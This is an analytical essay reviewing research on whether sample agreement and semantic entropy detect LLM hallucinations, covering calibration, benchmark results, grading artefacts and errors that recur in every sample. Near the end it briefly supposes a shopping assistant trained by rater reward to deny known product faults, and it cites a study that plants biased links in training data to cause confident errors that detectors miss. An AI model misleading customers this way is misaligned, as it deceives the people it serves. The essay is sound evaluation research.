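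Almost all the base models were well calibrated when they gave short or full-sentence answers. Larger or more accurate models were no better calibrated than the others. Even a model that is right only 20% of the time is calibrated if its confidence averages 20% and rises and falls with its accuracy.

Confidence was a much less reliable guide to accuracy for post-trained models and step-by-step answers. The table gives the calibration error of two Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct. This error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, smoothed across nearby confidence levels, so zero is perfect.

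| Version and style of answer | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, step by step | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, short answer | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, step by step | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error near 0.95 is possible only if the samples almost always agree and the answer is almost always wrong. This result may not be typical of post-trained models. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length even when told to give just the answer, and the researchers discarded those long responses, so the ones that remained may be unusual. Still, the sentence-length answers were also far too confident.

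On step-by-step answers, by contrast, the base models are underconfident. On GSM8K, the majority answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If 60% of samples agree on an answer that is almost always right, the confidence is about 40 points too low. A detector with a fixed threshold would raise false alarms on such questions rather than miss errors.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps separate the effect of the training method from other differences between models. The versions were the base model, one further trained to imitate example responses, and one that was then also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the responses that raters prefer. The imitation version, trained with the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, stayed better calibrated than the preference-trained version, which was badly miscalibrated.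 This fits the proposed mechanism, which depends on that loss, but the comparison covers only one family of models. In the summary of the study's 2026 conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues make the broader claim that "instruction-tuning procedures" in general break calibration, whereas the 2025 summary attributed the problem to reinforcement learning.

They also tested foresight directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. They scored each add-on by its loss minus the model's semantic entropy, a difference that is zero for a perfect prediction. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on did well. Calibration was poor where the add-on did badly, which was on step-by-step answers and on full-sentence answers from the smallest model. This correlation supports the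 account but does not prove it, as it comes from 15 combinations of model and answer style on one set of questions.

### What calibration does and does not promise

Calibration describes an average over a set of questions, so it guarantees nothing about a particular answer. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on each of 100 questions, half about history and half about chemistry, and is right on 45 of the history questions and 25 of the chemistry questions. It is calibrated on the whole set, since 70 of its answers are right, but it is overconfident on chemistry, where half its answers are wrong. Under the proposed mechanism, a model can be calibrated on each subject separately only if it can tell which subject a question belongs to. Telling history from chemistry is easy, but it may be hard to recognize a question that looks ordinary and contains a trap.

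A perfectly calibrated model would also always be right when it gives one meaning a probability of 1. Wrong answers that a model would repeat however often it was asked are therefore direct evidence of miscalibration, and their frequency measures how badly calibrated the model is at full confidence.

That measurement needs many samples. With ten samples, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is 0.9 on every question would be unanimous on about a third of the questions, and one in ten of those answers would be wrong. With 50 samples, it would be unanimous on only about 0.5% of questions. Tests that use five or ten samples therefore count some ordinary uncertainty as consistent error.

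Sampling settings also matter, because the argument concerns the model's unaltered probabilities at temperature 1. Suppose a calibrated model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.84 and 0.16, so about 84% of samples agree on an answer that is still right only 70% of the time. Excluding unlikely tokens, as Farquhar and colleagues did, can also raise agreement without making the answers more accurate.

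### Being calibrated and telling right from wrong

A calibrated model can still be useless for finding errors. The table compares three imaginary models that each answer 75% of questions correctly. The risk score is one minus the semantic confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy at that confidence | Average gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 on every question | 75% | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 on half, 0.55 on half | 95% and 55% | 0 | 0.77 |
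| C | 1.00 on half, 0.90 on half | 95% and 55% | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's confidence never varies, so it cannot help anyone decide which answers to check. Model C ranks the questions exactly as B does, so it has the same AUROC even though it is badly overconfident. 5% of its most confident answers are wrong, although its confidence implies that none of them are.

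To rank answers, a detector therefore only needs accuracy to tend to rise with agreement, as premise 2 claims. Semantic calibration is a stronger condition, under which the level of agreement can also be read as the probability that an answer is correct.

### Long scientific answers

A newer benchmark seems to contradict the finding that post-training and step-by-step reasoning damage calibration. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 post-trained models, five of them built to reason at length. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the reasoning models averaged about 4,200 tokens per response. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and compared agreement with three other confidence scores, based on token probabilities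 or on the model's assessment of its own answer. Only agreement was well calibrated. They present this as extending the results of Nakkiran and colleagues to harder reasoning, although that earlier study found poor calibration when models reasoned step by step.

Differences in measurement explain at least part of the conflict. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately and measured how often the model repeated its yes-or-no answer. "No" is correct for three of the four options, and a model can reject an absurd option every time even if it can't identify the right one. This is easier than settling on one open-ended answer. Only the arithmetic questions, where the samples had to reach the same number or quantity, closely resemble the earlier tests.

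The benchmark's main summary measure, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels, is also more lenient, because it can be perfect even when the two are far apart. Suppose that on every question six of ten samples give the right answer and the other four give different wrong ones. Müller and colleagues score every sample, so the right answers get a confidence of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1. Accuracy is 100% at the higher level and zero at the lower, so the correlation is 1. By the definition of semantic calibration, the same model is 40 points underconfident. The correlation alone therefore cannot show that a given level of agreement equals the chance of being right, but Müller and colleagues also plotted confidence against accuracy and judged the two well aligned.

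The two studies' findings also agree more than their summaries suggest. In the Qwen3 results above, the post-trained models had their smallest errors, 0.126 and 0.154, when they reasoned step by step, and nearly all models like those in the newer benchmark reason before answering. For such models, the evidence is stronger for using agreement to rank answers than for treating 80% agreement as an 80% chance of being right.

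*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) adds that calibration can differ between stages of the same response. A model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but its confidence in its finished chains of reasoning was more useful than that of the other models compared. Keeping only its high-confidence chains improved the vote. For a model trained by a different method, the relation was reversed, and the same filtering made the vote worse. A calibration result for one kind of post-training is therefore weak evidence about another.

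### Estimating the error rate without labels

If a model were known to be calibrated on a new task, its samples would reveal its error rate without any grading. The average semantic confidence would equal the accuracy of the majority answers, so an average of 0.8 over 1,000 questions would mean about 200 errors.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues had already explored a similar idea with image classifiers in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021). They trained pairs of networks on the same pictures with different random choices during training. Two networks that each have an error rate of ε can disagree on anything from none of the pictures, if they make identical errors, to a share of 2ε. In practice the two rates were close, with the error rate typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Jiang and colleagues also proved that the rates are equal on average if the networks'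 combined predictions are calibrated.

Suppose a model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and over many such questions those answers are right 70% and 30% of the time. Two independent samples disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. A single sample is wrong with the same probability, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7.

Semantic calibration is not enough to guarantee the equality, as Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. It covers only the top answer, and the probabilities of the other answers matter too. Suppose a model gives its top answer with probability 0.6 and one alternative with probability 0.4. The top answer is right 60% of the time, so it is calibrated, but whenever it is wrong, the correct answer is one the model never gives. Two samples then disagree 48% of the time, but a single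 sample is wrong 64% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration across all possible answers too strong a property to expect of language models in general.

Kirsch and Gal also object that the method is circular. It can estimate errors without labels only if the model is calibrated on the new data, and checking calibration requires labels from that data. It isn't safe to assume that calibration carries over from older data. In their experiments, groups of image classifiers were less well calibrated the more their members disagreed, which is when an estimate of the errors would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues found that the estimate remained accurate under many changes in picture style, but it failed for pretrained networks that were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches. Average semantic confidence has the same circularity. An average of 0.8 on a new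 task justifies an estimate of 200 errors in 1,000 answers only if there is reason, other than the agreement itself, to think the model is calibrated on that task.

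## Do the detectors work on tasks they have not seen?

Premise 3 is that a model's agreement with itself still correlates with accuracy on tasks nobody has graded. The original evidence for this comes from the 2024 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

### The experiment behind the claim

The questions came from five sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (questions typed into Google) and SVAMP (elementary arithmetic problems). Some sets supply a passage that contains the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues withheld these passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. They tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one Mistral Instruct) on 400 test questions from each set, which gave 30 combinations of model and question set.

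Each model answered every question in one sentence, and GPT-4 marked that answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers computed semantic entropy from ten more sampled answers and compared it with three other methods. The first, word-level entropy, measures how much the exact wording varies, without grouping answers by meaning. For the second, the researchers showed the model its own sampled answers, asked whether the main one was true, and used the probability of a "true" reply as the confidence. The third is a classifier trained on graded examples to predict mistakes from the model's internal state.

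| Method | Graded examples from the task | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | none | 0.790 |
| Word-level entropy | none | 0.691 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | up to 20 | 0.698 |
| Trained classifier | 400 | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy gave a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one about four times in five. Its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. Farquhar and colleagues gave no standard errors for these averages. For a single combination with 200 right and 200 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a lead of 0.1 averaged over 30 combinations is very unlikely to be due to chance.

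This supports premise 3, because the same procedure worked on five subjects and, in a modified form, on biographies written by GPT-4. But all five sets consist of short questions with one expected answer, and the models' answers averaged 96 characters. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the detector works across subjects than that it works on other kinds of text, such as contracts or computer programs.

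The figure of 0.79 also depends on the set-up. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports a rerun of semantic entropy on the same five datasets. For one model, semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.65, ranging from 0.544 on NQ-Open to 0.767 on SVAMP. A different model, prompt or grader could explain much of the gap between 0.65 and 0.79, and someone with a new task cannot know which figure to expect.

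### Why the trained classifier did worse on new questions

A language model represents each token it processes as a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 2 7B. The classifier in the 2024 experiment multiplied each number in the final hidden state by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a probability that the answer was right. Training set the weights to best separate right answers from wrong ones among the graded examples.

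Farquhar and colleagues then trained the classifier on one question set and tested it on another, and its scores fell. Semantic entropy has no classifier to train, so this mismatch between training and test questions could not lower its scores.

The drop occurs because a classifier can learn which topics a model gets wrong in the training set. Suppose a model's mistakes on a trivia set are mostly about minor athletes. A classifier can then do well by giving a large weight to numbers that are high when the topic is sport. On arithmetic problems those numbers are unrelated to mistakes, and on easy sports questions they cause false alarms. With 4,096 weights and only 400 examples, many weightings would perfectly separate the right training answers from the wrong ones, and we cannot tell from the examples which would work on other tasks.

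Semantic entropy detected errors better than the classifier even when the classifier's training and test questions came from the same set. Farquhar and colleagues inferred that arbitrary errors are a principal kind of error, because a classifier can in principle learn to spot any kind, including consistent ones, yet theirs did worse than a method that detects only arbitrary errors. This inference depends on how good the classifier is, and theirs was a simple one.

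Better-trained classifiers have since reversed the result. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for the full comparison. All the detectors that needed repeated answers used the same five samples. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column is for a detector that scores an answer by how much the other samples contradict it, according to an entailment model. The third is for one that uses how many words the samples share. The last is for a classifier trained on hidden states averaged over the whole answer.

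| Task | Semantic entropy | Entailment check | Word overlap | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 sets) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Summaries | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| School mathematics (2 sets) | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Questions that apply theorems | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Writing code (2 sets) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
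| Calling software tools | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The classifier scores highest in every row, with its largest lead on tool calls. But Li and colleagues trained it on 60% of each dataset and tested it on another 20%, so it always had graded answers from the task it was tested on. The scores in the last column could not be obtained for a task that nobody has graded. The benchmark shows how much labels from the same task help, and the 2024 experiment shows how much of that benefit is lost when the labels come from a different task.

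The other three columns bear on premise 3, and they are less encouraging than the 2024 results. Semantic entropy is at or near chance on three of the seven kinds of task. Newer post-training tends to make a model's answers more alike, which may explain part of the drop. The scoring method explains another part. On school mathematics, semantic entropy scored 0.51 while the entailment check reached 0.81 with the same samples, so the samples disagreed in a way that revealed errors, which semantic entropy missed.

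### What "without labels" covers

Semantic entropy can be computed without knowing the correct answer, but turning it into a working error detector requires several choices. Researchers have usually used graded data to help make them.

The entailment model was trained on labelled sentence pairs. The labels concern what the sentences mean, not whether they are true, so they can exist before the new task does. Using them is harmless as long as the new task's answers resemble the sentences in those pairs.

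Choosing between methods without graded answers is a more serious problem. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 to compare answers in their question-answering experiment partly because it led to good detection, which they could know only from graded answers. Others can reuse that choice on a new task, but it may be wrong there. Li and colleagues found that the best way to score the samples varied between models even on the same questions. On school mathematics, the entailment check beat word overlap 0.81 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lost 0.61 to 0.82 for Qwen3 14B. Someone with a third model and no graded answers could not tell which to use.

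It can even be unclear whether a higher score signals a wrong answer or a right one. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on four small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, with 50 questions in each of three subject areas. A plain self-consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.638, but three of the six detectors, including semantic entropy, tended to give higher risk scores to right answers than to wrong ones. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.4 into 0.6, but only labels can show that the score should be reversed. The study is small, and such weak models may behave unusually, but the problem may be more common than it looks because published tables can hide it. The main results of Li and colleagues include more than 500 AUROCs, with dozens close to 0.5 but none below it. Chance alone should have put some below, so the labels may have helped to set each score's direction.

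The alarm threshold is the choice that matters most in practice, and AUROC does not test it. Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones at some threshold. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers on two tasks.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before flagging | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 60 | 150 |
| Right answers not flagged | 640 | 400 |
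| Errors among unflagged answers | 9% | 27% |

The detector works equally well on both tasks, but a user who set the threshold on the easier one and expected 9% errors would get three times as many on the harder one. Differences in difficulty can be much larger. In Cherif's tests, the rate of wrong answers varied 37-fold between subject areas. The share of answers flagged would probably change too. If the new task calls for longer answers, the samples form more clusters, and a threshold that flagged a quarter of trivia answers might flag nearly every answer.

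There are two ways to deal with this. One is to set the threshold by how much time reviewers have, for example by flagging the riskiest tenth of answers. This needs no labels, but it gives no information about errors in the other nine-tenths. The other is to grade a small sample of the unflagged answers. If a reviewer checks 100 of them and finds nine errors, the true error rate among unflagged answers is probably between 5% and 16%. Grading a sample takes far less work than training a classifier and would often be worth doing, but the system then needs some labels.

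### How the graders affect the scores

An AUROC also depends on how a study marks answers as right or wrong. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with the reference answer. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both. If the reference is "Portugal" and the model answers "Fado is the national music of Portugal", they share one word out of a total of eight, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. This is below the usual cut-off of 0.3, so the correct answer is marked wrong.

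ROUGE-L is most likely to mark a correct answer wrong when the answer is long, and this can inflate a detector's results. A detector whose risk score merely rises with answer length gets credit for flagging these correct answers as errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checked the grading by having three people judge each of 200 answers from Mistral 7B. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked wrong, the people judged only 40% to be wrong. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers, the figure was 74%. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two automatic graders disagreed, so both would do better on ordinary answers.

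They then graded six detectors both ways on NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. The table gives average AUROCs for three of them. Perplexity measures how little probability the model assigned to its own answer, and EigenScore measures how much the samples' hidden states differ.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
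| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

The study's abstract reports drops of up to 45.9%. The largest was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a 31% drop from the original score; the abstract's figure divides the drop by the lower score instead. Semantic entropy declined the least of the six detectors, gaining slightly on one model and losing 0.07 on the other.

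Answer length alone also detects errors, which weakens the case for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones, even when the judge graded them. When the prompts included a few solved examples, the average length of the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Average length equalled or beat semantic entropy on two of the six combinations of model and question set. The correlations between the two scores were 0.44 and 0.63.

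Another length score, the standard deviation of the samples' lengths, reached 0.751 for Llama but only 0.610 for Mistral. This score rises when the samples differ in length, which makes it a crude self-consistency detector, so its success on Llama is little evidence against comparing samples. Average length does not measure disagreement, so its results raise the possibility that semantic entropy succeeds partly because longer answers form more clusters. If so, semantic entropy would lose that part of its success on a task where long answers are no more error-prone than short ones. The 2024 experiment did not test length as a competing detector, so it cannot show whether length explains some of semantic entropy's success.

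However, the criticism of word overlap barely applies to that experiment's main result, because GPT-4 graded the sentence-length answers, and Farquhar and colleagues checked its grades against human ones. They used word overlap only in a supplementary test with answers of a few words, where it does less harm. A model used as a judge also makes mistakes, but random mistakes make a detector look worse. If half the answers are wrong and the judge misgrades a random 5%, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.77. Grading mistakes can inflate the AUROC only if they correlate with the detector's score, as ROUGE-L's mistakes correlate with length.

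### A theorem about detection from correct examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved a result that seems to threaten premise 3. They imagine a list of all possible statements and a collection of possible worlds, each of which makes some statements true and the rest false. The detector does not know which world is the actual one. It receives true statements one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary who must eventually include every true statement. It can also look up whether the language model can produce any given statement. After each new true statement, it must judge whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if its judgments are all correct from some point onwards.

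They proved that a detector can succeed for a collection of worlds only if true statements alone are enough to identify the actual world. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 exactly which collections meet this condition, and few do.

Even in a simple case, an adversary can prevent a detector from ever settling on the right verdict. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world they are all true, and in each of the others exactly one is false. The model can produce every statement, so it errs in every world except the first. The adversary withholds statement 1 and presents the others in order. If statement 1 never appears, it is false and the model errs, so a successful detector must eventually give that verdict. Once it does, the adversary presents statement 1 and withholds the next statement that has not yet appeared. The detector must eventually give the same verdict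 again, and the adversary repeats the process forever. Every statement then appears at some point, so all of them are true and the model never errs, yet the detector has given the wrong verdict infinitely many times.

The paper uses a different example, which appears to contain a mistake. Its worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the paper states that no detector works for them. But one does, because the smallest number presented so far eventually identifies the world. The theorem does not rely on this example.

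The difficulty disappears if the adversary must present every statement, true or false, with its correct label. The detector checks each false statement and gives the verdict "errs" as soon as it finds one that the model can produce. Any such statement appears after finitely many steps, so the detector eventually gives this verdict for every model that can produce a falsehood, and never for one that can't. This method works for every collection of worlds that can be arranged in a numbered list. Karbasi and colleagues see this as a theoretical reason why human feedback on errors has been so useful in practice.

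Karbasi and colleagues study a simplified setting with no prompts, in which every statement is clearly true or false, the true examples contain no mistakes, and the detector has unlimited computing power. They argue that these simplifications make their negative result stronger, because the real problem is messier. This argument assumes that the detector's goal is the same in both settings, but theirs is far stricter than a user's. Their detector must decide whether the model can ever produce a falsehood, and it must eventually be right in every possible world, against an adversary. We already know that any real language model can produce falsehoods. A self-consistency detector only has to identify which answers are more likely to be wrong, and do so better than chance on the questions people actually ask. The theorem does not rule out an AUROC of 0.79, or even 0.99, on that task. Karbasi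 and colleagues also leave open a more relaxed version of their problem, in which the detector reports whether the density of falsehoods exceeds some limit.

The theorem's setting also lacks the signal that self-consistency detectors rely on, because it represents a model only as the set of statements it can produce, with no record of how often it produces each. Adding frequencies would not be enough to make the detector work, because an adversary could choose a model whose frequencies were unrelated to the truth. Real models' frequencies are more informative, for the reasons behind premise 2, but this depends on how developers trained the models, and it may hold on one task and fail on another. The theorem shows that every detector needs some assumption about how a model's outputs relate to the truth, so a label-free detector may work well on a new task but cannot be guaranteed to.

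### Mathematics and code

Only one of the five question sets in the 2024 experiment involved any reasoning, and its problems were at elementary-school level. Newer benchmarks include harder tasks, and the detectors perform much worse on most of these benchmarks.

*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) tested the same detectors on biographies and competition mathematics. The best correlation between score and correctness was 0.78 on the biographies and 0.31 on the mathematics. The biography sentences were those Manakul and colleagues had collected. The mathematics set was 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each problem. The researchers picked one at random and graded it against a solution written by a person, and the detectors scored it by comparing it with the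 other four. Only 137 of the 998 graded solutions were fully correct.

Muhammed and colleagues conclude that the detectors reliably catch wrong solutions but cannot recognise right ones. Much of that contrast comes from their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common each kind of answer is. Because 86% of the solutions had flaws, random scores would get about 0.86 for finding flawed solutions and 0.14 for finding correct ones. The detectors' 0.80 to 0.96 for finding flawed solutions is therefore less impressive than it looks. For finding correct solutions, the detectors that asked a language model whether the samples supported the solution got between 0.24 and 0.58, which is worse than they did on biographies but well above chance.

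Long solutions are also hard to compare. Muhammed and colleagues point out that two solutions can share most of their steps and end in different numbers, while two others take different routes to the same number. An entailment model that reads the whole text may treat the first pair as equivalent and the second as different. This could explain why semantic entropy did so badly on school mathematics in the tests by Li and colleagues. Comparing only the final answers, as Wang and colleagues did for their majority vote, avoids the problem. This doesn't require the correct answer, though one must know that the final number is what matters.

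Having models answer without reasoning does not help. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested small models this way in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. With Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.75 on TriviaQA, 0.51 on the GSM8K word problems and 0.47 on the HumanEval programming tasks. With the 1.7B version, the AUROCs were 0.70, 0.46 and 0.53. The models solved very few of the word problems, so the AUROCs for those are imprecise, with margins of three to four points. But the models' samples on these problems mostly agreed, and the confidence derived from semantic entropy exceeded accuracy by 84 points for the larger model and 92 for the smaller. Nakkiran and colleagues found similar overconfidence in short answers from post-trained Qwen models.

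For code, the cause of failure is clear and there is a partial fix. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o models on 1,711 programming problems. It counted a Python or Java program as correct if it passed all its tests, and an SQL database query as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. Semantic entropy with an entailment model was close to useless for detecting errors. The entailment model was trained on ordinary sentences, and it put almost all the programs for a problem in one cluster. But nearly identical programs can give different results, for example when one has "<" where the other has "≤".

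Bouchard and colleagues replaced the entailment model with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. They kept the rest of the method the same, with ten samples per problem.

| Language | Problems | AUROC with entailment model | AUROC with language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 0.50–0.53 (0.74 for one model) | 0.83–0.86 |
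| SQL | 270 | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Java | 386 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |

The Python scores are higher than the average that Farquhar and colleagues reported for questions in plain English. So agreement between samples tracks correctness in at least one domain far from trivia, when the method of comparing samples suits the domain. The judge still makes mistakes, especially on SQL, where it may have separated over 40% of the queries that belonged together. Separating them wrongly raises the entropy, which causes false alarms more than missed errors. Detection remains weak on Java even with the better judge. Bouchard and colleagues suspect that Java's rigid structure makes the samples less varied.

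A user could have noticed without any labels that the entailment model had failed, because it put all the programs for nearly every problem into a single cluster even though they visibly differed. Reading a few dozen clusters is a quick way to check for this failure on a new task. It would not reveal a score that rates wrong answers as more reliable than right ones, or a model whose programs all contain the same bug.

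## Answers that are wrong every time

If all ten programs that a model writes for a task contain the same bug, comparing the programs will not reveal it. Such consistent errors are the main counterexample to premise 2. How much they weaken the premise depends on what share of a model's errors they make up and whether they can be detected without grading the answers.

### Where consistent errors come from

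Misconceptions in the training text are one source of these errors. If most of the people who wrote about the Great Wall of China claimed that it is visible from the Moon, a model trained on their writing will give that claim a high probability, and its samples will agree on it.

A model can also learn a false answer from true statements. Suppose that most people with a certain family name in the training text were born in Iceland. A model may then answer "Iceland" every time it is asked about someone with that name whose birthplace it never learned. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) planted such links between family names and personal attributes in a model's training data, which led to confident errors that detectors missed. The paper also proves, for a simplified class of learning methods, that any method that generalises well must rely on such links. A method that only memorises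 its examples makes errors that are easy to detect, but it does badly on new cases.

Systematic faults of reasoning are another source. A model may misread a problem the same way each time, or always apply the same wrong rule. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how alike a model's wrong answers are with and without written reasoning. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models that can work in either mode, so nothing else about the model changed. Each model answered every problem eight times at temperature 0.6. For a problem with n wrong answers, of which nₐ gave the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

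C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Six wrong answers split 4, 1 and 1 give 12/30, or 0.4. The table shows the average over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

| Problems | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
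| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without it in all ten comparisons. Many of the individual differences are imprecise, so the evidence is that all ten went in the same direction. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning in all nine cases with enough problems to compare. This may be because writing out the steps removes random slips and leaves the errors that come from misunderstanding the problem.

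Reasoning also greatly reduced errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But disagreement is less reliable for detecting the errors that remain.

Developers can also train a model to give false answers, whether or not they mean to. Suppose raters reward a shopping assistant for telling customers that a product has no known faults. Training makes that reply more likely, and with enough training it will appear in every sample. The assistant might still list the faults correctly when an engineer asks in a different setting.

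Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that semantic entropy can detect consistent errors from any of these sources. They argue that consistent and arbitrary errors have similar symptoms but different mechanisms, and need separate methods. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." He added that the most dangerous failures of AI are confident and systematic. Consistent errors are therefore a problem for anyone who reads the 2024 study's results as showing that an unflagged answer is probably true, but they do not refute the study itself.

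In multiple-choice tests, samples can agree for a reason unrelated to the subject. Althoubi summarises a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. In a separate check, shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the samples agreed on an option's position in the list rather than its content. The 48% is a rough figure because the data came from students' course work and nobody recorded the exact model versions.

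### Why disagreement cannot reveal them

A consistent error has a semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible score. Many right answers also score zero. Suppose the samples are unanimous on 80% of the questions a model gets right. A random right answer then ties with a random consistent error 80% of the time, and each tie counts as half in the AUROC. The other 20% of the time, the right answer has the higher entropy, which counts as zero. The AUROC on consistent errors is therefore 0.8 × ½, or 0.40.

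In general, if a share z of right answers scores zero,

AUROC on consistent errors = z/2

This value cannot exceed 0.5, and it reaches that only if every right answer is also unanimous. Any lower value is worse than guessing, because a reviewer who follows the scores will check some right answers before reaching any of these errors. The result holds for every detector that gives unanimous answers its lowest risk score, however it measures disagreement among the rest.

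Extra samples make this figure slightly worse. A right answer with a probability of 0.95 is unanimous in 60% of ten-sample runs but in only 8% of fifty-sample runs, so z falls as the number of samples rises. If the model gives an answer with probability 1, disagreement stays at zero for any number of samples.

A model's errors are usually a mixture. Let c be the share of errors that are consistent, and let A be the AUROC on the arbitrary ones. A random error is consistent with probability c, so

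overall AUROC = c × z/2 + (1 − c) × A

The table uses z = 0.9. The detector finds arbitrary errors well in the middle column (A = 0.9) and perfectly in the last.

| Share of errors that are consistent | Overall AUROC if A = 0.9 | Overall AUROC if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported could therefore come from a detector that is very good on three-quarters of the errors and cannot detect the rest, or from one that is moderately good on all of them. If the detector is moderately good on all errors, a user can keep catching more of them by lowering the alarm threshold. If it cannot detect a quarter of them, the user can catch that quarter only by withholding every answer, including all the unanimous right ones.

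### How often they occur

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted both kinds of error in nine post-trained models, five from Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. For each question, the model gave a main answer at temperature 0 and 15 samples at temperature 0.5. A wrong main answer counted as a consistent error if an entailment model judged that all 15 samples had the same meaning. Every other wrong main answer counted as inconsistent, which here means arbitrary.

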